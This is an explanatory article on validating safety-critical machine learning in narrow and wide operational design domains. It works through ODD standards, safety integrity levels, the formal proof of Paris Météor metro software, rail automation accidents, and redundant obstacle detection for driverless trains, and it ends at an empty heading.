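# Validating safety-critical machine learning in narrow and wide operational design domains

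## What is an operational design domain, and what makes one narrow or wide?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work: the places it may go, the infrastructure there, the weather, the traffic and the speed. The term comes from driving automation, and engineers now also use it for trains, aircraft and ships. The ODD matters because any safety claim applies to a particular set of conditions. Evidence that a driverless metro train is safe in its tunnel does little to show that it would be safe on a line with level crossings.

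Machine learning makes the conditions harder to define precisely. A learned component is a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. One example is the network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. This is a perception task, meaning that it turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings ("pedestrian ahead, 30 metres"). Engineers have shown the safety of rule-based machines in controlled surroundings for decades, but a driverless car in a city uses learned perception in surroundings that nobody controls.

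### The definition and its attributes

*J3016* (2021), the driving automation vocabulary published by the engineering society SAE International, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions a system is designed for. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Many later standards repeat this definition. The examples in *J3016* vary widely in scope. One vehicle drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A truck carries parts by day from a sea port to a warehouse 30 miles away along one prescribed route. Another system can drive on any controlled-access freeway when traffic is slow, the weather is fair and the lane markings are good.

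SAE also grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 system doesn't need that person, because it can bring itself to a minimal risk condition (a stable state, usually a stop) when it cannot continue. Systems at both levels can drive only inside their ODD, while a level 5 system would have no ODD limits.

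The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) sorts the conditions into three groups. Scenery is whatever stays in place, including road geometry, lanes, signs, surfaces, junctions and temporary structures. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery even though their state changes. Environmental conditions are temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself. The grouping comes from BSI's *PAS 1883:2020* (2020), which the British standards body withdrew in March 2025. Its successor, *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard.

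*A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024) adds a fourth group, operational conditions, to the three from the road standard, because an automated train also has to take over the driver's work of supervising doors, talking to dispatchers and diagnosing faults.

### The domain on paper and the conditions in service

An ODD is a specification, and a vehicle in service may meet conditions that its designers left out. ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of real conditions where the vehicle is deployed, and the current operational domain, which is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. If the target domain extends beyond the ODD, the vehicle needs a way to detect the boundary and fall back safely. ISO also acknowledges that no practical ODD will cover every attribute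 or occurrence in the target domain.

It can also be unclear when a vehicle has left its ODD. In one of SAE's examples, a level 3 highway feature that requires visible lane lines reaches a stretch where they have faded. It continues for a while using a map, its other sensors and the vehicle in front. When the lines disappear again for longer, it prompts the person to take over. The first gap need not count as an exit from the ODD, because the system determines when a change calls for a fallback.

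*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report on low-speed automated vehicles by the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA for the UK Department for Transport, says the target domain should name actual routes or areas, not generic attributes that might fit many towns. In its example, tests in Greenwich and Coventry would not justify approval for a route in Milton Keynes. The report concludes that roads vary too much for "go-anywhere" approvals in the foreseeable future.

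*Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems*, from WMG at the University of Warwick, divides the safety case in the same way. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated domain. The first case covers the system in its ODD and remains valid until the system changes. The second covers the system in a particular place, and the operator has to make a new one for each deployment.

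An ODD lists the situations a system may meet, but not how often each kind occurs in real use. Those frequencies make up the operational profile, and any estimate of how often the system will fail needs them. Two towns can share every attribute on the ODD checklist and still have different operational profiles. Both may have roundabouts and cyclists, but a car might meet a cyclist on a roundabout ten times a day in one town and once a month in the other.

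### Verification, validation and hazard rates

Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. Suppose the specification requires a car to brake for anything its software classifies as a pedestrian within 40 metres. If the car does so in every test, the engineers have verified that requirement. Validation is checking that a system that meets its specification is safe in real use. The same car could pass every test and still hit a pedestrian whom the software had classified as something else. Verification needs a complete specification, and nobody has one for perception, because no written rule separates all images containing a pedestrian from all images that do not.

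A hazard is a state that can lead to harm, such as a train moving with a door open. The tolerable hazard rate is the highest accepted frequency of a dangerous failure per hour of operation; a railway might accept one wrong "track clear" signal in 100 million hours. Engineers group these rates into safety integrity levels (SILs), numbered 1 to 4. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom (2026), gives the bands for a single function. SIL 1 runs from 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 runs from 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸. In the paper's example, the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking (the equipment that prevents conflicting routes) and train speed control are at SIL 4, and door management is at SIL 3.

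Lefebvre Renard and colleagues translate SIL 4 as one failure in 100,000 years, which fits only the strict end of the band. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous running, and 10⁻⁸ means one in about 11,400. The interval is shorter across a fleet. A hundred copies of a function running continuously at 10⁻⁸ per hour would together produce a dangerous failure about once in 114 years.

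The same engineers point out that machine-learning models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, far short of any SIL. The gap is real, but accuracy is measured per input, while a hazard rate counts dangerous failures per hour. A detector that processes ten images a second gives 36,000 answers an hour, so at 99 per cent accuracy about 360 of them are wrong. Most of those errors may be harmless, because the next image corrects them or because nothing was in the way. If every error were dangerous and independent of the others, the detector would need an error rate below about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per image to stay under 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. To turn an accuracy into a hazard rate, engineers have to know how often dangerous situations arise (the operational profile), how strongly errors in successive images are correlated, and how the rest of the vehicle responds to a wrong answer.

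### What makes a domain wide

A domain is narrow to the degree that people can list and enforce its safety-relevant conditions, and wide to the degree that they cannot. Size matters little. A metro network with a hundred kilometres of sealed track is narrower than one busy market square. A domain can also be wide even if its description is short. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an association that develops standards for automotive testing, gives the example of a low-speed shuttle on predefined urban routes. The routes are fixed, but pedestrians and cyclists can still cross them at any time.

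Width has at least five dimensions, and the table below compares four domains on them. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases, and particular lines and roads will differ.

| | Closed metro | Railway on open track | Motorway | City street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many conditions vary? | Few: fixed route, known stations, often no weather | More: weather, vegetation, level crossings, several kinds of train | Many: weather, light, roadworks, traffic density, on a simple layout | Very many, in combinations that nobody has listed |
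| Can the operator enforce them? | Largely | Partly: signalling separates trains, but animals and fallen trees get in | Little beyond the vehicle's own speed, lane and hours of service | Little beyond the vehicle's own speed, route and hours of service |
| Do other people act freely? | Mainly passengers at the platform | At stations and crossings, and when they trespass | Other drivers, within a fairly regular pattern | Drivers, cyclists, pedestrians, children, road workers |
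| How large is the sensor input? | Small: position, speed, permission to proceed | Small where signalling protects the train; large where it must detect obstacles | Large: camera images and other sensor data | Large, with more kinds of object to tell apart |
| Is stopping safe? | Usually, though passengers may need to leave a tunnel | Usually, but only after a long braking distance | Often not: a car at rest in a live lane is itself a hazard | Often at low speed, though the car may block a junction or an ambulance |

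The first dimension grows faster than a checklist suggests because conditions combine. Twenty conditions with five settings each give about 95 trillion combinations, so a tester can cover every setting of every condition and still have tested almost none of the combinations. Some combinations never occur and many make no difference to safety, but someone has to show which ones. In practice, according to WMG, rule-based control works well for a train with limited track changes, a plane in clear skies or a ship on the open ocean. A motorway is the closest road to these simple environments, but other cars and weather soon make it more complex.

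An operator can list a condition in an ODD without being able to enforce it. A metro operator can build a barrier to keep people off the track, but the operator of a city car has no authority over who steps off the kerb. The car's operator mostly controls the car's own conduct, such as its speed, its route and whether it goes out in snow. Factories can also control the surroundings. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe a neural network that inspects welds from photographs, within an ODD that limits brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and displacement of the piece (5 millimetres), and a factory can hold its camera and lamps to those limits.

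Other people deserve a dimension of their own because, unlike rain, they react to what the vehicle does. Drivers who learn that automated cars always give way may start to cut in front of them, so the deployment itself would change the operational profile. Railways remove most of this freedom to react. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon write that only trained staff drive trains, there is no private traffic, and in faultless operation no two trains may occupy the same section of track. They add that accident databases still contain many unplanned events, particularly where trains run on sight, as in shunting.

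The domains differ greatly in how much sensor input they involve. A metro's protection system can work from a few numbers: the train's position, its speed and how far it may go. One colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels holds about 6.2 million numbers. Railways can work with so little partly for physical reasons. A heavy train on steel wheels takes so long to brake that, according to Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, onboard perception is useful only where the train runs on sight, for instance while entering a station. At full speed, the signalling has to guarantee in advance that the track is clear. The train also cannot swerve, so its control software has fewer decisions to make but no alternative if braking is not enough.

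These dimensions do not move together, so ranking domains from narrow to wide on one scale can mislead. The motorway has a simpler layout and more regular traffic than the city street, but is a worse place to stop. Weld inspection has a very large sensor input and almost complete enforcement. Railway automation grades can mislead in the same way. At the highest, Grade of Automation 4, no driver or other staff need be on board. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon note that the grades apply solely to urban lines separate from other traffic, although people often use them for other railways. Grade 4 describes who is on board, without indicating whether the track is fenced.

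### A domain in words and a domain in data

Suppose an ODD permits "light rain". People can interpret that phrase differently, and one remedy is to set a measurable limit. The scope of BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, its guide to the ISO standard, includes detailed examples of how to describe rainfall and wind in space and time. A developer can then write a limit in millimetres per hour, over a stated area and period. But a camera-based network receives arrays of pixel values, not rainfall measurements, and the same rainfall produces very different arrays depending on whether a drop sits on the lens, the road shines or the sun is low.

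Ryan and McDermid (2024) build a general objection on this in their SAFECOMP position paper, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* They argue that the domain in which a network actually works differs in kind from the one that humans describe, so engineers who let the human description guide all their testing will miss hazards and gain false confidence. Their examples include a painting on a wall that a widely used object detector classified as a bus, and the March 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and lost the trajectory information, even though a road, a pedestrian and a bicycle would all be on the checklist for an ordinary city ODD.

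The mismatch also runs the other way, and Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that fog or rain must be as hard for a network as they are for people. A test programme that concentrates on bad weather for that reason may focus on the wrong conditions. They propose that engineers probe the trained network to find where it works, look for ways to contain the gaps through the wider system, and retrain only where a gap is dangerous and cannot be contained otherwise. They say they do not know how feasible this is. The two failures show that a network can fail in a condition that satisfies the written ODD, but they do not establish how large the mismatch usually is.

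Another line of work starts from recorded data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2026) addresses a weakness in domains that experts write by hand. Experts can often state a range for each parameter, but they struggle to describe how the parameters are connected, for example how the right landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Separate ranges define a box, but the true domain may fill only an oddly shaped part of it.

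Their method treats every recorded condition as a point xᵢ in a space of parameters. Each point carries a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition x, the method combines the bells into one score:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two recorded points each give x a value of 0.5, and all others give 0, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold from held-back data and a stated allowance for wrongly excluding good conditions. If engineers also supply conditions they know to be outside the domain, the algorithm shrinks the bells that contribute most until all of those conditions score below a lower limit. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic problems and one aviation case.

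This helps with combinations, but it does not remove Ryan and McDermid's objection, because the axes of the space are still parameters that somebody chose to record. If nobody logged water on the lens, more flights will not add it to the space. Membership also means only that a condition resembles conditions the engineers accepted as part of the domain. Showing that the system behaves safely there requires separate evidence.

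Engineers can supply that evidence through mathematical proof, redundant equipment, failure statistics, tests in simulated scenarios, and monitors that check the system while it runs. Which of these methods need a narrow domain, and in which dimension must it be narrow? A method that needs a small sensor input might still work where pedestrians act freely. One that relies on a safe stop might work in unlisted weather but be useless in the fast lane, where stopping is unsafe.

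## How is a driverless metro line shown to be safe?

A driverless metro line is the classic example of validation by construction. Engineers design the trains and their surroundings together so that safety follows from proved properties and enforced conditions, and they use testing to confirm the result. Tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people and objects off the track. Signalling equipment reserves a stretch of track for each train, and an onboard computer ensures that the train can stop before the end of it. If any of this equipment fails, the train stops.

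At the end of 2023, 60 urban areas had at least one metro line at Grade of Automation 4 (GoA 4), according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). These lines totalled 2,279 km and made up 11 per cent of the world's metro length and 14 per cent of its 831 lines. Five years earlier the total was 1,026 km, according to UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020). UITP then expected the length to triple by 2023, but it slightly more than doubled. Riyadh's driverless network came later and has six lines and 176 km of track, according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros* (2025). *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* (2026), a promotional study by the operating company RATP Dev, cites a forecast that the world total will double by 2030.

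### Keeping people and objects off the track

A closed metro keeps most obstacles off the track, whereas an ordinary railway relies on the driver to watch for them. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison of fully automated metros, such as Nuremberg's, to horizontal lifts. The trains run in isolated and mostly enclosed surroundings, so they need neither person detection nor computer vision on board. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) likewise treats unexpected obstacles as negligible where a line has secured tracks and platform screen doors.

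"Negligible" is a judgement about risk. Someone can still climb a fence, and a maintenance worker can leave a tool in the tunnel. The operator accepts the remaining risk because the barriers make such events rare. That judgement holds only while someone maintains the barriers.

Enclosing a line is also expensive. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists completely new infrastructure and new trains among the constraints on automatic metros. An operator can instead convert an old line, as Paris did with line 1 about a decade earlier, but that conversion still involved doors on every platform and a new fleet.

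Platform doors introduce a hazard, because people can fall onto the track if a door opens with no train behind it. The door controller must therefore confirm that a train is standing at the platform before it opens any doors. On Paris line 14, trains and platform doors exchange this information over dedicated communication lines (Lecomte, 2007, *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems*).

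### Exclusive permission to move

Signalling prevents collisions between trains by dividing the line into blocks and allowing only one train into each block at a time. The traditional sensor is the track circuit, which sends a weak current through the rails to a receiver. A train's axles connect the two rails and divert the current, so the receiver detects nothing and the signalling treats the block as occupied. A broken wire or a dead battery also cuts off the current, so the usual failures keep trains out of a free block rather than letting them into an occupied one.

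*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes how line 14 refines this scheme. Track circuits have a minimum length, which limits how closely trains can follow one another, so the designers divided each circuit into "virtual blocks". In every computing cycle, a trackside computer works out which virtual blocks a train occupies or might occupy. It uses the track circuits, optical barriers across the track, position messages from the trains and the result of the previous cycle. It then sends each automatic train a target, a physical point that the train must not pass.

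The more general name for this permission is a movement authority. The interlocking, which prevents conflicting routes, decides whether to grant one by evaluating statements that are either true or false. A simplified rule might be:

permission to enter block 3 = (block 3 is free) AND (the points are locked) AND (no other train has permission to enter block 3)

A junction with 40 such true-or-false inputs has about 1.1 trillion possible states. Nobody can test them all on real equipment, but a proof can cover them because the rules treat large groups of states alike. Writing about the Paris transport operator in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, Bonvoisin likewise contrasts mathematical proof, which covers every possible behaviour, with tests, which only sample them.

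Such a proof may also rely on facts about how the real equipment works. *Encapsulating Formal Methods within Domain Specific Languages* (2014) sets out formal rules for extending a movement authority along a route, including one that allows only one extension at a time. The paper's justification for this rule is that the Invensys control systems handle at most one route request at a time. If a later product handled two requests at once, engineers would have to prove the result again.

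Onboard equipment is divided in a similar way. Bonvoisin's diagram of the Paris system separates automatic train operation, which drives the train and stops it at the platform, from automatic train protection, which enforces a speed limit that falls as the train approaches the furthest point it is authorised to reach. Only the protection software is "vital", meaning that safety depends on it. A mistake in the driving software may leave the train a few metres past the platform doors, but if the train goes too fast, the protection software applies the emergency brake. Engineers therefore have much less software to prove correct than the train contains.

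### Proving that a train can always stop

The central property of train protection is that a train can always stop before the end of its movement authority. Engineers call such a property an invariant because it must stay true at every step.

Let x be the position of the front of the train in metres, v its speed in metres per second, and m the end of its authority. Let b be the guaranteed braking rate, the deceleration that the brakes achieve even in bad conditions. A train that brakes at rate b takes v/b seconds to stop and moves at an average speed of v/2 meanwhile, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. The invariant is:

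x + v²/(2b) ≤ m

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with a guaranteed braking rate of 1 m/s², the train needs 200 metres to stop. But it is not enough for the computer to start braking when 200 metres remain, because it makes decisions at intervals. Suppose each decision stays in force for T seconds, and the train can accelerate at up to A m/s². If the computer allows acceleration, then by the next decision the train may have travelled vT + AT²/2 metres and reached a speed of v + AT. The invariant must still hold at that moment. After some algebra, the condition for allowing acceleration is:

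x + v²/(2b) + (1 + A/b)(vT + AT²/2) ≤ m

If the condition fails, the program brakes. With T = 0.5 seconds and A = 1 m/s², the extra term at 20 metres per second is 20.25 metres, so the train may accelerate only if at least 220.25 metres remain. Suppose 230 metres remain. The train accelerates for half a second, covers 10.125 metres and reaches 20.5 metres per second. It now has 219.875 metres left and needs 210.125 metres to stop, so the invariant holds. Accelerating again at the new speed would require 230.875 metres, so the program brakes, and the train stops 9.75 metres before the end of its authority.

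To prove the program correct for every speed and position, engineers have to establish three statements:

- The invariant holds at the start. A stationary train inside its authority satisfies it, because v is zero.
- The invariant implies safety. A braking distance is never negative, so x can never exceed m.
- Every cycle preserves the invariant. If the train accelerates, the program has already checked the condition above. If it brakes, each metre it travels reduces the remaining braking distance by a metre, so the left side of the invariant stays the same.

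*Towards Physical Hybrid Systems* (2019) uses the same pattern for a toy train that accelerates below a speed of 100 and brakes when it reaches 100. The train touches 100 for an instant, so the paper proves only that its speed is below 100 at almost every moment. The toy controller reacts the instant the speed reaches the limit, but a real computer checks at intervals, which is why the metro example needs its additional 20.25 metres.

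The authority can change while the train is moving. The signalling may shorten it only if the train can still stop before the new end, since a reduction could otherwise break the invariant. An extension is always safe because it increases m. In the case study in *Automatic Verification of Parametric Specifications with Complex Topologies* (2010), the onboard controller updates the train's position, checks whether the train has come too close to the end of its segment, and requests more track from the trackside controller. The trackside controller may deny the request, which is safe because the train can still stop within its existing authority.

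The proof also depends on the braking rate, b. On a 3 per cent downhill slope, gravity cancels about 0.29 m/s² of the braking, and the stopping distance from 20 metres per second rises from 200 to about 283 metres. If an engineer left out the slope, the train could be unsafe even though the proof was valid. Real protection software therefore computes its braking curve from the track's geometry, including its slopes (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020, *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*). It also has to allow for errors in the measured position and for the time the brakes take to build up force.

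### The Météor project on Paris line 14

Paris opened line 14, which its builders called Météor, in October 1998. It was the city's first driverless metro and became the best-known use of mathematical proof in railway software. The operator, RATP, had reason to want proof after its experience with SACEM, a computerised protection system with more than 60,000 lines of code that it introduced on the suburban line RER A in the 1980s. RATP had become concerned about the SACEM software and had specialists reconstruct a mathematical model of it. According to Bonvoisin, they found about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the engineers corrected before the system entered service in 1989. For Météor, RATP and the developer, Matra Transport International, decided to prove the software while writing it.

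They used the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial had developed for this purpose. In B, an engineer first writes an abstract machine, which lists the variables, states an invariant and describes each operation by its effect. For the stopping rule, the abstract operation might be "set the brake on or off in any way that preserves the invariant", which leaves the calculation open. The engineer then writes a refinement that adds detail, such as comparing the remaining distance with a braking distance. After further refinements, the engineer writes the implementation, which uses only constructs found in ordinary programming languages. A translator converts it into Ada, a language common in safety-critical systems.

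At each stage, a tool called Atelier B generates small theorems called proof obligations. Some state that an operation preserves the invariant, and others that a refinement does not contradict the more abstract version. If engineers prove them all, the implementation satisfies the original specification. Lecomte and colleagues add that the specification must differ enough from the algorithm, because otherwise the engineers would only prove that the algorithm matches a copy of itself.

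Boulanger and Gallardo, who worked on RATP's validation, count 1,150 B components with about 115,000 lines. They also count 27,800 proof obligations, all of them proved. Lecomte gives over 110,000 lines of B and 86,000 lines of Ada. Bonvoisin gives 150,000 lines of Ada, which probably includes data, since Boulanger and Gallardo use the same figure for code and data together.

Software found most of the proofs without help. Mentré (2014), in *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, cites a paper by Abrial that says people had to guide 8.1 per cent of them, or about 2,250 proofs, which took 7.1 person-months. For a later system on New York's Canarsie line, Mentré reports that writing the software requirements in formal language took 28 person-months, while refinement, interactive proof and functional testing took nine each. About half of the effort therefore went into stating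 what the software should do.

A proved program can still give a wrong answer if the processor that runs it fails. Matra therefore combined B with the Vital Coded Processor, according to *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999). It stores numbers in a code that a hardware fault is likely to break. Suppose the computer multiplies every number by 97 before using it. Then 5 becomes 485 and 7 becomes 679, and their sum, 1,164, is again a multiple of 97. If a faulty circuit turns 1,164 into 1,165, a separate checker finds that the result is not a multiple of 97 and cuts the signal that holds the brakes off. One random error in 97 would still get through, so practical codes use much larger numbers. They also add signatures to catch a correct-looking value that belongs to another variable or an earlier cycle.

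Boulanger and Gallardo describe a second validation that RATP carried out instead of relying on the developer's proof, deliberately using different methods. RATP's team built its own models of the safety functions, used them to work out the correct result of each test, and ran more than 5,000 tests on real equipment connected to a simulator. The team raised 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions in three applications. The developer corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final version was released.

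These figures qualify Lecomte's well-known claim that nobody detected any bug after the proof was complete, either in later testing or in service. Lecomte adds that the software was still at version 1.0 in 2007. Both accounts can be true. RATP's team worked in parallel with development, so it may have found its anomalies in versions that the developers had not finished proving. Some may also have been differences between the software and what RATP wanted, which a proof against the written specification cannot detect. Neither account gives enough detail to tell whether these explanations are right. Nearly nine years of service without a corrected version is good evidence about the finished program, but the reports come from the developer, the operator and ClearSy, the company behind Atelier B, all of which had invested in the method.

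More proof of the code would not address the 400 criticisms, because a proof takes the specification as given. It also takes the data as given. Météor's developers kept the program separate from the data describing the line, such as the position of each block and set of points, so that the same code could run on every trackside computer. RATP then checked the data by reversing the process that had generated them and comparing the result with the originals, which revealed many errors. On other lines, according to Lecomte and colleagues, engineers used to spend more than six months checking about 100,000 items of data against 1,000 rules by hand. Tools now do this in minutes, once someone has written the rules in mathematical form.

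B has since spread to many other metros. Lecomte and colleagues report that more than 100 use one Alstom product with B software. But even RATP did not use B for its new interlockings. It found the method too far from the ordinary skills of signalling engineers, and no supplier offered a computerised interlocking developed in B. RATP chose a different modelling language and had software check the models automatically. Lecomte and colleagues, who sell formal methods, also warn that a proved program cannot reach safety integrity level 4 by itself. The safety case must also cover the hardware and its failures, and the specification of the whole system.

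### Accidents outside the proof

On 1 June 2019, a five-car driverless train on the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama left the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffer at the end of the track, injuring 17 of its 25 passengers. It had travelled only about 25 metres, according to The Japan Times (2019), and the operator said the train had confirmed its change of direction before departing.

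The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) explains how a train could report one direction and travel in the other. The cable that carried the direction command to the motor controller had rubbed against a steel part in the equipment room until its insulation wore through and it broke. Without a signal, the controller used the last direction in its memory, which was towards the buffer. The onboard unit took its direction status from a different circuit and reported to the station that everything was normal. No function detected backward movement, so nothing triggered an emergency stop. The Board considers most of these steps probable or highly probable, and is certain only that the train departed the wrong way.

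Two assumptions failed here. The loss of a safety-related signal should have stopped the train, but the controller's memory allowed it to continue. The status message also described a command elsewhere in the train instead of the one that reached the motors. A proof of the stopping rule would not have revealed either problem, because the rule is based on the assumption that a train with permission to go forward does so. The Board also found that the operator, the train manufacturer and the equipment manufacturer had not sufficiently agreed on the design concept and specifications, so nobody noticed the danger at the interfaces between their parts.

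In May 2021, an automated passenger train on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line collided with an empty, manually driven train, injuring more than 200 people. The argument from movement authorities holds only if every train on the line obeys its authority, and a manually driven train may not. Boulanger and Gallardo acknowledge this for Météor, which allowed for trains with and without drivers. Its computers fully control the automatic trains, but a driver can override an order to stop. When a person takes over, for example to move a defective train, safety depends on the driver, the control room and their procedures, which the proofs in B do not cover.

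A third kind of accident can happen at the platform. In January 2022, a passenger died after platform doors caught her at a station on Shanghai's driverless Line 15. The safety argument for platform doors assumes that everyone is either on the platform or in the train when it departs, but a person can be in the gap between the platform doors and the train doors even when both are closed. Some lines therefore put light beams or other sensors in the gap, adding another simple measurement to the conditions for departure.

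### No learned component

The classic safety functions of a driverless metro contain no learned component. Interlocking, train protection and door control follow written rules, and their inputs are positions, speeds and true-or-false values. Météor shows that engineers can prove more than 100,000 lines of such rules against a specification. But it provides no method for validating a neural network that has to recognise a person on the track, because the enclosed line removed the need to recognise one.

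Engineers made this choice in an early platform-door project. Before equipping a whole line with doors, RATP wanted to try them at three stations on line 13, whose existing trains it could not modify. ClearSy therefore had to develop a door controller that could detect a train's arrival and the opening of its doors without any message from the train. According to Lecomte, RATP first imagined using two laser scanners on the platform and two independent image-recognition programs. The engineers abandoned this plan because they considered it too risky to develop two independent programs that agreed with each other in the short time available. Instead, they used infrared, radar and laser sensors and looked for the sequence of signals that an arriving train produces.

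The B model for this controller covered sensors that worked normally. A separate team estimated how often outside disturbances would occur and calculated whether the system would still meet safety integrity level 3. An eight-month trial with about 96,000 trains confirmed the estimates, which was possible because the disturbances were frequent enough to count, and nobody observed a fault. The trial was far too short to measure the target, a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, because three platforms accumulate at most about 17,500 hours in eight months.

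The simple sensors were enough because an arriving train is easy to detect. It is large, it always follows the same track, and its doors open in a known place. A person lying on an open railway line is harder to detect because they are small and could be anywhere along it.

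## What changes when a driverless train runs on open track?

People, animals and vehicles can get onto an open railway line, so a train with nobody on board needs obstacle detection in place of a driver watching the track. Engineers cannot write rules that recognise every obstacle in a camera image, so most designs use a neural network for at least part of this task.

Much of the metro's safety argument still applies, because signalling and train protection work as before and stopping is usually safe. The main difference is that the track has no barrier around it. An open line is therefore an example of how learned perception changes a safety case when most of the domain is still narrow.

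### Confining the neural network to perception

*Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, by Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, proposes a design that strictly separates learned components from conventional ones. Neural networks may only report what is around the train, and a conventional program, the kernel, decides how to respond. If an obstacle is far away, the kernel slows the train with the ordinary brakes, since the obstacle may move, and stops the train if it doesn't. If the obstacle is too close for the ordinary brakes, the kernel applies the emergency brakes.

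The kernel also chooses among four modes: normal running, slower running when something is wrong, remote control by a person, and manual driving. Fixed rules govern every change of mode. Haxthausen and colleagues wrote a formal model of the kernel to show that it needs no machine learning, so engineers could prove it correct the same way they do metro software.

Such a proof would assume that the perception report is correct and show only that the train then stops in time. The dangerous event is now a report of "no obstacle" when there is one. Falsely reporting an obstacle only delays the train.

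To make this event rarer, the design gives each perception module two channels. One might use a neural network and the other conventional image processing, or both might use neural networks trained differently. A voter compares the two outputs and chooses the safer one. If either channel reports an obstacle, so does the module, and if the channels disagree about the distance, the voter takes the shorter one. If they keep disagreeing for long, the module reports a fault.

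The proposal is a thought experiment. Haxthausen and colleagues conclude that freight trains, metros and trams of this kind could be certified but high-speed passenger trains could not, because they know of no obstacle detection that works reliably above 120 km/h. At the metro example's braking rate of 1 m/s², a train needs about 560 metres to stop from 120 km/h and about 3.5 kilometres from 300 km/h. In an image 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 10-degree field of view, a person half a metre wide would span about ten pixels at 560 metres and fewer than two at 3.5 kilometres. Freight trains brake less sharply, so even at 120 km/h they need to detect obstacles more than 560 metres away.

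Existing European railway standards offer no guidance on machine learning and, according to an analysis cited by Haxthausen and colleagues, forbid it above SIL 1. The three researchers therefore judged their design against UL 4600, a newer standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Their verdict means that engineers could organise a complete safety argument for such a train, but showing that any detector is good enough to support that argument requires quantitative evidence.

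### A calculation with six channels

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska set a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, for a freight train running at up to 120 km/h. They consider this strict enough because a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would.

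The calculation has four steps:

- Each channel misses an obstacle with probability 0.04. Published error rates suggested to them that neither type of channel would get below 0.02.
- A module misses it only if both channels do. If they err independently, the probability is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
- The train carries three modules and brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. It therefore misses the obstacle only if all three modules do, with probability 0.0016³, or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
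- A demand is an occasion on which there is an obstacle or the sensor data are degraded. With two demands every 24 hours, the hazard rate is (2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This result, achieved with cameras alone, is almost 300 times better than the target. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a function can already be certified for slow freight trains.

One intermediate figure in the paper is wrong. For a single module, the formula gives (2/24) × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, but the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is roughly the result for one demand a day instead of two. The paper's range for a module, 0.0016 to 0.005, also looks wrong, because squaring the channel errors of 0.02 to 0.1 gives 0.0004 to 0.01. Neither discrepancy affects the final result, and a single module misses the target at either hourly rate.

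The calculation depends little on how reliable each channel is. If each one missed one obstacle in ten, the result would be 0.1⁶/12, or about 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which still meets the target. Almost all of the calculated safety comes from multiplying six probabilities together, which is valid only if the channels err independently.

Suppose that all three modules miss 1 per cent of the obstacles that any one module misses, perhaps because the obstacle is a person in dark clothing at dusk. These shared misses alone contribute (2/24) × 0.0016 × 0.01, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 13 times the tolerable rate and nearly 4,000 times the calculated rate. A fleet of 100 trains running continuously would miss an obstacle about every ten months. To meet the target, the modules may share no more than about one miss in 1,300.

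Misses shared within a module raise the hazard rate less than misses shared between modules. If a tenth of each channel's misses were also misses for its partner, but the three modules remained independent, the hazard rate would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Independence between modules therefore matters most, but all three use cameras and cover the same scene.

### Do different detectors make different mistakes?

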